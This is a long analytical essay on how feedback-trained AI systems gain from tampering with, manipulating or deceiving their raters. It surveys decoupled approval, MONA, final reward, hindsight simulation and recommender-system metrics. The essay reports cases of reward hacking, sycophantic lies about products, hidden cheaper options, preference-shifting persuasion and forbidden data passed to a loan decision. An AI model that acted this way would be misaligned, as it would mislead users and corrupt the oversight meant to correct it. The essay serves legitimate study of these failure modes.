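An overseer's judgement of an action is less useful if the action has already changed how the overseer judges it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) begin *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* with an assistant that learns to make its user easier to satisfy, perhaps by getting the user into the habit of giving high ratings. They define "tampering" as any interference with the feedback a system learns from.

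Their remedy is to have the system draw two actions independently from the same policy in each situation. The system carries out one, the overseer rates the other, and training reinforces only the rated action.

Suppose an overseer gives an honest action 6 and a tampering action 4, but carrying out the tampering action adds 10 to the next rating. If the overseer always rates the action just taken, tampering gets 14 and honesty gets 6. Now suppose the system draws the action it carries out separately from the action the overseer rates, and carries out the tampering action half the time. The boost then averages 5 whichever action the overseer rates, so it no longer favours tampering, and honesty gets 11 on average while tampering gets 9.

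Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing the blocks. The overseer was a neural network that could already do the task and did not specifically penalise tampering. The researchers used Q-learning and a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probability of each action directly.

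| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average points from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Plain approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Plain approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

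The last row comes from an agent that could gain nothing by moving the blocks, so its rate of 6 per cent is probably accidental. Plain approval training was myopic and already removed most of the tampering. Those agents moved blocks they came across on the way to the apples but did not seek them out. Decoupling reduced this opportunistic tampering further without lowering the score.

The mathematical guarantee assumes that tampering changes the ratings of all actions by the same amount. This is true in the earlier example of a person who comes to rate everything 20 points higher, so the increase would cancel out. But Uesato and colleagues warn about "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise only their own ratings. Bob's conversion is of this kind, because it makes him like conspiracy theories and dislike their absence.

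Decoupling could still help Bob if the system seldom shows him conspiracy theories. Suppose it shows him one with probability p and he then rates a separately drawn action. His average rating is 200p − 100 for showing a theory and 10 − 110p for doing nothing. If p is 5 per cent, the averages are −90 and 4.5, so training favours doing nothing. If p is above about 35 per cent, training favours showing the theories. Plain approval would favour showing them at any p if Bob gave his rating after each exposure, since he would already believe the theory. Uesato and colleagues likewise suspect that their method still works if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to future work.

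Chatbots raise a further problem because an overseer usually has to read a proposed reply to judge it, whereas they can judge a proposal to push a block without anyone pushing it. If the reply is persuasive and the overseer is its intended reader, asking them to judge it has much the same effect as sending it. Users would also have to rate replies that were not part of their conversation, which takes more work and imagination than clicking thumbs up or down.

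### When the overseer is the user

In Christiano's example, Hugh supervises Arthur's work. A user who supervises their own assistant is both the judge of its actions and the person those actions may change.

Suppose Alice decides whether to approve each of an assistant's suggestions by predicting whether she will be glad of it in a month. If the assistant soothes her worries, she really will be satisfied, so an accurate prediction leads her to approve the suggestion. She needs to ask how she would become satisfied, and whether she accepts that process today.

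Filan put a similar case to Lindner, in which an AI that makes chemicals happens to make one that leaves its overseer slightly woozy and content. The overseer imagines taking it, foresees giving a thumbs up, and so approves it now. Training then favours slightly stronger versions, even though every step is myopic. Lindner could not rule this out, but he thought such cases unlikely. He said the later reward was influencing the approval.

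They agreed that the most dangerous overseer is one with partial foresight, who foresees the high rating but not the bad means of achieving it. Someone who doesn't foresee the rating has no reason to approve the step that leads to it, and someone who also foresees the means will object. Users thinking about their own future satisfaction may often have only partial foresight, because they fail to imagine how their preferences will change.

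Approval can also drift when the system has no incentive to change it. If months of recommendations happen to make Alice care less about her health, she will approve of different suggestions, and the system will learn from her new standard. MONA does not reward the system for causing this change, but it does not prevent it either.

A separate overseer, such as a dietitian, avoids some of these problems. The dietitian does not get hungry on Thursday when Alice does, and can check whether fast food would make Alice's condition worse. But the dietitian has to decide which changes in Alice are welcome, and Alice may disagree. Developers who use another AI model as the overseer would also have to check its judgement, because Sharma and colleagues found mistakes in Anthropic's reward model.

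### How much fits into one step

MONA protects only against strategies that span more than one step. In a chat, the natural step is one reply. A long reply can open with a moving story, answer the objections the story raises, and end with a recommendation. Training treats the reply as one action, so a good score reinforces the story for its effect on how the recommendation is received.

Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm in it. An overseer could rate a reply paragraph by paragraph, but this takes more work, and a paragraph that prepares the reader for the next may look harmless on its own. For agents that use computers, the discussion under the companion post suggests larger steps, each containing perhaps a hundred small operations. Uesato and colleagues also expect overseers to find larger actions easier to judge, but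 warn that a single large action could set off a long sequence that includes tampering.

### What the method costs

A system trained with MONA does not learn strategies whose value its overseer cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. They think MONA would have made such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

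Filan doubted that this example shows much of a loss, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. People can often recognise a good idea they would not have thought of, and Lindner said this happens to him with students' research proposals. The paper also proves that if approval accurately reflects how well an expert could continue after each action, the trained system will do at least as well as the expert.

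In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for then-current systems. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, so they should improve monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who cannot accept even rare hidden failures of a safety property they care greatly about, and who do not trust the monitor to catch them all.

Gradual changes in users' preferences may fit that exception better than most problems do. A monitor can search for false statements or malicious code, but a user who has come to like what the system offers will not complain, and each reply may look fine on its own.

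The drawbacks of this approach also depend on the product. A chatbot whose training already treats each reply separately is not optimised over a long horizon anyway, so its developer would mainly have to pay for better judgements. A tutor or an eating assistant that learns over months would lose more. The tutor could still learn to set a hard exercise, and the eating assistant to refuse a burger, if the overseer understood why that would help later, but both would miss any strategy that helped for reasons the overseer could not see.

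## Does a rating of overall satisfaction remove the incentive?

If a student rates a whole term of tutoring after it ends, the tutor can learn any method that leaves the student satisfied, including methods an overseer would not have approved in advance. But the tutor may also learn to change what satisfies the student.

### The case for asking at the end

People are often better judges of an experience once it is over. At the end of the month, Alice can weigh the burger she didn't get against the days when she felt well. Carroll and colleagues' main reason for trusting retrospective judgements is that people generally refine their wants and evaluations over time.

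An overall rating can also count harms that single ratings miss. In the earlier clickbait example, a system that adds up immediate ratings over ten items gets its highest total, 53 points, by showing nine pieces of news at 5 points each and then clickbait at 8. Ending with clickbait works because the session is over before the user's disappointment can lower any rating.

Now suppose the user judges all ten items afterwards. If the last one was clickbait, the disillusioned user gives each of the nine pieces of news only 2 points and the clickbait 0, for a total of 9 × 2 + 0 = 18. Ten pieces of news would get 50 points. Even in a session of one item, clickbait scores lower than news, with 0 points instead of 5.

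Asking for a rating at the end also lets a system make changes that people come to value. Diana hates being nudged off the sofa, but once she has energy she rates the nudge 100. An AI trainer that she rates after exercising will therefore learn to nudge her.

### The changed user as judge

Carroll and colleagues call the matching objective final reward. In the notation used earlier, the system maximises

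U_FR = R_θ_H(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ_H(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_H(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

where θ_H is the user's cognitive state after the last action. Under real-time reward, each version of the user judges the action taken at that moment. Under final reward, the last version judges all of them, including actions that an earlier version would have rated very differently.

With only one step, the result is the same as when Bob rates a conspiracy theory just after reading it. Showing him one earns 100, and doing nothing earns 10. His original rating of −100 is never counted, because he no longer holds that view by the time he gives his rating.

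| Steps counted | Always do nothing (either objective) | Always show conspiracy theories, ratings given at the time | Always show conspiracy theories, judged at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

With final reward, converting Bob is worthwhile from the first step instead of the third, and the strength of his objection makes no difference. The last column would stay the same even if he rated his first exposure at −10,000. Carroll and colleagues therefore think final reward gives a system even more of a "carte blanche" to influence people than real-time reward does.

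Brief influence just before the user gives their verdict may also be enough, as when a restaurant brings free chocolates with the feedback card. In the earlier example, a person prefers inaction by 5 points in both states but rates everything 20 points higher once changed. Over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50. Nine steps of inaction followed by one step of influence earn 9 × 25 + 20 = 245, because the changed person rates all ten steps.

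### How closely a survey matches final reward

A satisfaction survey is similar but not identical to this objective. Final reward sums the final user's judgements of every action, whereas a survey collects one number, which depends on what the user remembers and may not equal any such sum. A five-point scale also limits the gain from influence. If Alice would have given the month a 4 anyway, the assistant can gain at most one point by changing her preferences, but training can still favour a policy that produces a small gain.

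A survey could also ask Alice whether she is glad that her attitude to food has changed. The formal model leaves this out. In a DR-MDP, users rate actions but cannot directly rate a move from one cognitive state to another, which Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation. The question would help if Alice liked her meals but resented how the assistant had influenced her. If the assistant had also made her comfortable with the change, the question would not help, because that influence would affect her answer to it as well as her rating of the meals.

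Repeating the survey brings back the incentive to plan ahead. Suppose Alice answers every month and the developer trains the assistant on the year's total score. Each answer depends on her preferences at the time, so changing them in January can raise all the later scores.

A rating of a single reply can have the same problem on a small scale. Carroll and colleagues note that standard RLHF for language models resembles final reward, because annotators compare replies after reading them. A reply can flatter the annotator, sound authoritative or hide information before the annotator chooses. Rating whole interactions instead of single actions therefore does not by itself introduce or remove the problem, but a longer interaction gives the system more opportunities to influence the rater before the rating.

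### What regret can reveal

The clickbait reader has become harder to please and gives the system a lower rating, while Bob has become easier to please and answers the same question with a higher one.

Alice could end up like either of them. Suppose she ate fast food only because the assistant had lied about its effects. If a blood test then shows that her health is getting worse, she will probably rate the month badly, whatever she thought of the reply at the time. In that case, an overall rating discourages the lie better than a thumbs up given on the day.

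Now suppose the assistant gradually persuaded her to stop worrying about her health. The same blood test doesn't bother her. Like Alice in the paper, she endorses the influence that made her satisfied, so her high score is sincere and would not alert the developer to that influence.

A rating of overall satisfaction can expose influence that a user comes to regret, but not influence that changes the standard by which the user judges. It also cannot capture regret that comes after the rating. For example, a bad diet may take years to do its damage, and a survey at the end of the month would miss it.

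The later Alice is the one who has to live her life, which is a reason to let her satisfaction decide. Carroll and colleagues take this view seriously, since overriding her present wishes for the sake of old ones would disregard her autonomy. Under final reward, though, the assistant can influence which preferences Alice later judges by. Someone can think that people's later preferences usually deserve priority without extending this to preferences that an assistant produced because they led to higher scores.

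Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence about regret from real conversations. In one group of about 50 cases, some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. In another group of about 50, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other false accounts of reality that Claude had endorsed. Some ended relationships, cancelled subscriptions or confronted people as a result. Most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret.

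A question about overall satisfaction would probably have caught many of the problems in the first group but few in the second. The second group also shows that the survey can miss a false belief as easily as a changed preference, if the user never finds out that the belief is false. The comparison is rough because the researchers could detect regret only when users expressed it in the same conversation. They found no confirmed cases in which Claude had distorted a user's value judgements, but they warn against treating this as evidence that there were none, since people can lose touch with their own values without noticing.

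### Satisfaction surveys on video platforms

Video platforms have used surveys for years to correct for the weaknesses of clicks and viewing time. YouTube explained in 2021 that it had added watch time to its recommendation system in 2012 because people often clicked on videos that turned out not to be what they wanted. Views immediately fell by 20 per cent. But people also regret some of what they watch, so the company began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Because few people answer, YouTube trained a model to predict everyone else's ratings, and it checks the predictions against real answers left out of the training data.

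According to Search Engine Journal, Beaupré of YouTube still described the aim in 2025 as long-term viewer satisfaction, and named likes, dislikes and survey responses among the signals. These are mostly ratings of single videos. Viewers have a little hindsight when they give them, since the video is over, but the ratings do not measure how a month of watching has gone. A viewer who has just watched a persuasive conspiracy video could give it five stars.

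YouTube acknowledges this problem. It says that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but that it still does not want to recommend them. Human evaluators judge whether such material is inaccurate, deceptive or potentially harmful, and a model trained on their judgements extends them to all videos. These assessments can override clicks, watch time and surveys. After YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019, the time that US non-subscribers spent watching them through recommendations fell by 70 per cent. YouTube's surveys helped somewhat, because most viewers said they did not want such videos. The surveys failed with the small group who liked them, and a changed standard would be hardest to detect in that group.

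Fortune (2019) described a similar difficulty with popular YouTube stars whose videos troubled advertisers and critics. Loyal viewers tend to click "like" and give glowing survey responses. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford University, told the magazine that at a certain point "people are preaching to the choir". Viewers who dislike a channel stop watching it and no longer receive surveys about it. A high average rating may then show that the channel has kept the viewers who like it, but not whether it changed anyone's preferences.

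Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey with a narrower question. Facebook asks randomly chosen users, as they watch short videos, how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. Meta trained a small model on the answers. When the older rules labelled a video as a match, users agreed 48.3 per cent of the time. With the new model, they agreed 63.2 per cent of the time. The ranking system now gives videos with high predicted scores a modest boost and demotes those with low ones.

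In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and low ones fell by 6.84 per cent. Total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent, and Meta also reports that more users kept coming back. This is good evidence that asking people is a better way to find videos they like than guessing from their behaviour. It is little evidence about whether recommendations influence people's interests, because the survey measures how well videos match the interests people have now. If months of recommendations had narrowed someone's interests to one subject, videos on that subject would match those interests very well.

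### Recommenders trained for "long-term satisfaction"

Research on recommender systems often uses "long-term user satisfaction" to mean something measured without a survey. In *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, Xia, Peng and Wang (2026) combine a language model that picks varied categories of content with a second model that picks items within them. They tested the system on simulated users built from a video platform's records. Each session lasted at most 20 rounds, and users left sooner if the system kept showing them the same category.

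The measure of satisfaction was the total reward from clicks in a session. On one dataset, the new system scored 12.3, about a quarter more than the next best system's 9.8. But the average reward per round was almost the same, at 0.719 and 0.720. The whole gain came from longer sessions, which lasted 17.2 rounds instead of 13.5. On a second dataset, the new system again had the highest total, although several older methods earned more per round. The simulation's rule that repetition drives users away guaranteed that variety would lengthen sessions, though variety may well have made them more pleasant too.

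Two systems from industry use similar measures. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes a music recommender that researchers at the Russian technology company VK train for what they call long-term satisfaction. Each track earns 1 point if the listener likes it, plus up to 0.1 for the share of it they hear. The recommender maximises the discounted total over one listening session, with a discount factor of 0.9. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Pinterest that maximises predicted responses, such as saves, over a session. In a test on real users of a video service, it increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81 per cent. Among sessions with at least ten interactions, session depth rose by 4.71 per cent. The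 paper presents these figures as gains in satisfaction.

People tend to stay longer when they are enjoying themselves, so measures of time spent have some value. But they add up immediate reactions to single items, so they are closer to real-time reward than to an overall judgement. They lack the main advantage of asking at the end, because they count an hour of watching as a success even if the user regrets it. They keep the incentive to influence users that comes with a longer horizon, although one session may be too short for that influence to raise the total much. A developer who replaces clicks with "long-term satisfaction" may therefore have lengthened the horizon without changing the kind of feedback.

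### Ranking by what people say they want

Another approach is to rank a feed by what people say they want to see (their stated preferences) instead of by what they click on. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 806 Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see others like it. The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person valued most.

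Twitter's ranking selected tweets that expressed more anger, partisanship and hostility towards the reader's political opponents than the most recent tweets did. Participants valued its selection only slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary), and valued its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with the chronological one, so engagement was a poor guide to what people said they wanted, at least in politics.

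The feed built from stated preferences was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, and it made readers happier. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. The feed showed less hostility towards the reader's own side than Twitter's did, but about as much towards the other side. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

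Asking people what they want to see may correct for impulsive clicks while leaving their considered partisanship in place. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences reduced the bias towards people of the reader's own race or religion. They suspect that political loyalty is more deliberate than these biases, so reflection weakens it less. If an earlier feed had helped to create that loyalty, ranking by stated preferences would still reflect it.

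The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, a standard the readers had not supplied, hostility fell sharply and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not rise. They also looked at each feed at a single moment, so they could not show whether ranking by stated preferences changes those preferences over time.

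### OpenAI's turn to long-term satisfaction

After withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* to change how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not define the term or give a time period. In its fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI listed six improvements to how it tests, approves and announces updates. Long-term satisfaction was not among them, though OpenAI promised better A/B tests.

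OpenAI was more specific that August in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, so as not to rely only on whether people liked an answer in the moment. It said it cared more about whether people left having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes their return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

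These two measures could give different results in Alice's case. If the assistant soothes her worries and she enjoys talking to it, she may return every day. But she came to eat better, and a measure tied to her original purpose would record a failure. That result depends largely on whether OpenAI takes the purpose from what people say at the start or asks them at the end whether they got what they wanted. The post does not explain which it does, or whether either measure is used in training.

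Some other changes in the post do not rely on users' satisfaction. OpenAI said that ChatGPT should help people think through questions such as whether to leave a partner, rather than answer them. The company worked with more than 90 physicians to write criteria for judging long conversations. It proposed to judge its success by whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. Those staff would not have taken part in the conversation, so it would not have changed their standards.

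Ratings of single replies also remained important to OpenAI. According to *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a *Wall Street Journal* article from December 2025, GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on users' choices between two replies, a comparison that ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, referred to such user signals again in a memo to staff. The company may be using them alongside a longer-term measure, but it has not said publicly how much weight it gives each.

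## Does it help to wait for the consequences before rating?

A customer who rates a shopping chatbot before the television they ordered arrives has to rely on expectations that the chatbot has just influenced. A developer can ask for the rating after the delivery instead, when the customer can judge the television itself. Nothing else has to change, so the customer would still give one score to one conversation, and training could still be myopic.

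Waiting can take too long, and it means letting people suffer the results of bad advice. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the results, using a method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). A language model predicts what the user will do after the conversation and how that will turn out, and the rater sees this prediction before rating.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

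Liang and colleagues compare two estimates of what a conversation is worth to a user. Both start from EU(s, z; w), the total reward the user can expect from then on. Here s is the state of the world, including facts such as the television's resolution, z is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and w is what the user wants. The estimates are

foresight value = E[EU(s, z; w)], with s drawn from the user's beliefs, which depend on z

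hindsight value = E[EU(s, z; w)], with s drawn from the simulator's beliefs, which do not depend on z

In both cases, the conversation affects what the user does next. With the foresight value, it also affects how well the user expects things to go, so the chatbot can raise its score by making the user too hopeful. The simulator's predictions about the state of the world don't change with what the chatbot tells the user, provided the developer keeps the conversation out of the prompt for those predictions.

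Suppose a customer gains 1 point by buying a television with 8K resolution, loses 1 by buying one without it, and gets 0 by leaving. The television on offer has a 20 per cent chance of being 8K. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know, the customer leaves. If it assures the customer that the television is 8K, the customer becomes 95 per cent confident and buys it.

| Reply | What the customer does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
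|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | Leaves | 0 | 0 |
| False assurance | Buys | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 |

Training favours the lie if it uses foresight value and the honest answer if it uses hindsight value. This can work even if the simulator is inaccurate. If it wrongly estimated the chance of 8K at 40 per cent, the lie would score −0.2, still less than the honest answer. But if it estimated the chance at 60 per cent, the lie would score 0.2 and beat the honest answer, because it persuades the customer to buy something that the simulator overrates. The chatbot cannot make the simulator's errors worse, but it can still benefit from existing ones.

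Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how much of the future the rater needs to see. If the rater sees N steps and the developer discounts later rewards by γ, the estimated difference between two policies is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest possible reward − lowest possible reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 points when the rater sees no later steps, about 3.1 after ten steps and about 0.05 after fifty, so a rater who sees only a few later steps can still miss a lot.

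### The simulated shops, restaurants and courses

The researchers tested the method on chatbots that advise people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each simulated user chose among three options with different prices and eight other features, such as a television's resolution or a restaurant's vegan menu. Only the chatbot could see the features. Sometimes a feature was unspecified, so the chatbot could guess in the user's favour.

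A larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, simulated the users and predicted the outcomes. Each simulated user compared the service from two chatbots and chose the more satisfactory, either straight after the conversations or after learning how the purchases turned out. In the main version, called partial hindsight, the user learned only about the item they had bought. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training in each setting.

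They used two training methods. PPO fits a reward model to the comparisons, then has the chatbot keep trying new replies to get higher scores from that model. DPO trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. The results below are for Llama 2, a small chatbot model, in the shopping setting. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1. True utility, as described earlier, depends on whether the product is suitable and how much the shopper paid.

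| Training | When the user judged the service | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction was nearly perfect, but the average shopper would have been better off buying nothing. The restaurant and course chatbots showed the same pattern. Immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, and hindsight feedback raised true utility substantially.

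To check whether the result depended on the larger model, the researchers repeated the PPO test with the small chatbot model predicting the outcomes itself. True utility was 0.12, only a little lower than with the larger model.

The chatbots' honesty also changed on other tasks, although the training data contained only shopping conversations. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama 3 averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight. On a test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the figures were 0.685, 0.700 and 0.667, so training with hindsight brought only a small improvement.

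### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use two versions of a Llama 3 shopping chatbot, one trained on immediate feedback and the other with partial hindsight. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about that feature and the price before deciding whether to buy and then rating the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

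| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots, although their second ratings differed clearly. Hindsight training also made the immediate ratings more informative. They correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not significantly for the other.

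In a separate study, the researchers checked whether the simulated users behaved like people. Thirty participants judged each of ten shopping scenarios. The simulated users preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and their purchases matched people's 95 per cent of the time. This is reassuring for simple purchases, but ten scenarios is a small sample, and a majority vote hides differences between people.

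Hindsight also failed to stop a chatbot from leaving out a cheaper product. One simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. Because it had the right racks, the customer would have had no reason to regret the purchase without learning about the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to mislead people about prices or conceal them.

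People who buy nothing may learn even less from waiting. In the human study, they received no new information before their second rating. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot talked a user out of going to a film festival when the booking tool failed. A delayed rating would probably not reveal this, because the user would never see the films they had missed.

### False beliefs and changed preferences

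In both of Liang and colleagues' formulas, w is fixed, so the chatbot can change what the user believes but not what the user wants. Preferences were also fixed in the human study, since the researchers told participants what to look for and the task took about five minutes. The results are good evidence that hindsight can reduce the reward for raising false hopes, but the researchers did not directly test whether it reduces the reward for changing someone's preferences.

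The formal model therefore does not cover cases where a chatbot persuades a customer to stop caring whether their problem is resolved, and the customer is as satisfied after the delivery as before it.

Simulated consequences may work better than real ones here, if the person who sees them has not changed yet. Discussing the chemical that leaves an overseer woozy and content, Lindner told Filan (2025) that someone who watched a simulation of themselves taking it and then approving would be more suspicious than someone who rated after taking it. Bob might similarly be horrified by a preview of himself as a conspiracy theorist. But in RLHS the rater has already had the conversation, so a simulation would come too late if the conversation had changed their mind.

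Ratings from Claude's users fit this distinction between regret and continued belief. Potentially disempowering conversations received more thumbs up than usual. But Anthropic reports in its summary of the research by Sharma and colleagues that the rate fell below normal when users appeared to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice or adopted value judgements that were not theirs. Users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still gave favourable ratings.

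As with ratings of overall satisfaction, waiting helps only if the user learns something that could change their mind. In a random sample of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Later ratings seem to miss the false beliefs, which were the more common of the two harms. Both figures are probably too low because many users never report what happened.

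The comparison is observational. People choose whether to leave feedback, and those who come back to complain may differ from those who don't. Anthropic also did not ask the same users for ratings both before and after they acted.

### When approval depends on outcomes

In the shopping experiments, a good outcome meant the customer got a suitable product at a good price. Rating in hindsight is riskier when a system can produce an outcome that scores well for a bad reason. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by changing how they calculated approval in MONA, their method of training each action on its own reward plus an overseer's judgement of the action's prospects.

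The researchers used the loan task, in which a language model first rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality and then decides whether to grant the loan from the rewritten text alone. They built the data so that nationality always predicted the highest-scoring decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The model could therefore score higher by using the nationality it was supposed to remove.

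MONA prevented multi-step reward hacking when a language model judged the rewritten text without seeing what followed. The researchers then had a fixed model complete the task from the rewritten text, and used the score for its decision as approval for the rewrite instead. Multi-step reward hacking returned, even though training was still myopic and the fixed model did not learn. Changing only the nationality on an application changed the decisions, which showed that the rewritten text was passing on the forbidden information.

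The short horizon did not help because the approval already reflected the later result. Training gave the model being trained no incentive to cooperate with its future self, but it could still learn which texts led the fixed model to a high-scoring decision. An overseer who read only the text would have had no reason to prefer those versions.

Farquhar and colleagues describe hindsight feedback, as proposed by Liang and colleagues, as a remedy for sycophancy, a single-step problem. They say their own work concerns the drawbacks of hindsight feedback, particularly reward hacking over several steps. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it will be safer for overseers to judge actions in advance and deal with single-step problems in other ways, such as with better tools for checking the system's work.

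The two experiments are compatible. A chatbot can inflate a customer's forecast more easily than it can a television's resolution, so waiting improves the rating. The loan score was wrong from the start because it rewarded a decision based on nationality, and making approval depend on the outcome carried this error back to the first step. A rating from a user whose preferences have changed is more like the loan score, because waiting gives the system time to affect the standard the user judges the outcome by.

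Farquhar and colleagues rank six of the many options between pure prediction and real hindsight, from safest to least safe. The most cautious overseer approves only steps that would help the overseer finish the task personally. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful a step will be if the system carries on. The overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might predict a high score without explaining that it would come from a trick. Playing out the rest of the task in a simulator is riskier, especially if the AI system itself makes the simulated decisions. In the least safe option, the overseer watches what really happens and adds up the rewards, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

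RLHS seems closest to the version in which a person acts inside a simulator, because the simulated customer reads the chatbot's reply and then buys something. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a system can gain here by nudging the person towards an action that scores well for the wrong reason. The $950 dishwasher is a mild example.

### The debate between Ngo and Shah

Before either method existed, researchers had argued about the value of seeing consequences. In 2020, Richard Ngo questioned whether the benefits of myopic training outweighed its drawbacks, and Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, defended it.

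Ngo's first concern was that myopic training makes actions hard for an overseer to rate. If an AI agent sends an email, the overseer has to judge immediately whether that was a good idea. With a longer horizon, the overseer can give a reward of 0 at first, wait for the reply, and reward the agent then. Recognising a good result is usually easier than predicting which action will lead to it, so Ngo expected myopic systems to fall behind on difficult tasks.

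He also doubted that the short horizon made the best policy any safer. Suppose M(s, a) is the approval an overseer gives to action a in situation s. A developer can construct a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Long-horizon training on R then has the same best policy as myopic training on M. If refusing Alice a burger earns an approval of 5 today, the best action tomorrow would earn 4, and γ is 0.9, the equivalent reward for the refusal is 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. A system that looks ahead adds the 3.6 back and again values the refusal at 5.

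This equivalence holds only if the system cannot influence the feedback, as Ngo acknowledged, so it does not settle whether myopic training prevents manipulation. That part of the debate depended on when the overseer gives approval.

Shah pointed out that an overseer could watch a whole sequence of actions and then rate each one separately. Ngo called this "semi-myopia". The algorithm reinforces each action based only on its own rating, but the overseer has seen what came afterwards. Ratings would be better informed, and the algorithm would not need to infer which action deserved the credit.

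Ngo objected that waiting for the consequences would also bring back the incentive to manipulate. If a series of actions misleads the overseer into thinking the final result is wonderful, the overseer will look back and approve of every action that led to it, and training will reinforce them all. A long-horizon system that received one large reward at the end would learn much the same thing.

If Bob rates each action just before the system takes it, he gives the first conspiracy theory −100, and myopic training discourages it. If he waits until he has seen ten theories, he rates each of them 100, including the first. These ratings add up to 1,000, the same total as under final reward, even though each action receives only its own rating.

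Shah accepted that a developer worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions should ask for ratings before that many actions have passed. Ngo thought this would not be enough, because a competent overseer has to imagine what comes later. He gave the example of an AI system writing a novel one paragraph at a time, with pro-AI propaganda spread through it. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest, and may be persuaded by the imagined propaganda or simply foresee that the book will sell. Ngo argued that an overseer who cannot predict the book in that much detail also cannot reward good plans that depend on such details.

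When Filan put this example to him, Lindner agreed that a manipulative policy could be the best one under myopic training, but thought a system was much less likely to learn it. The argument seems to begin with a system that already plans far ahead and wants to deceive its overseer. A system that starts without such a plan would learn one only if the overseer preferred each early step towards it. Filan was less sure, since an early step might look good to the overseer by accident.

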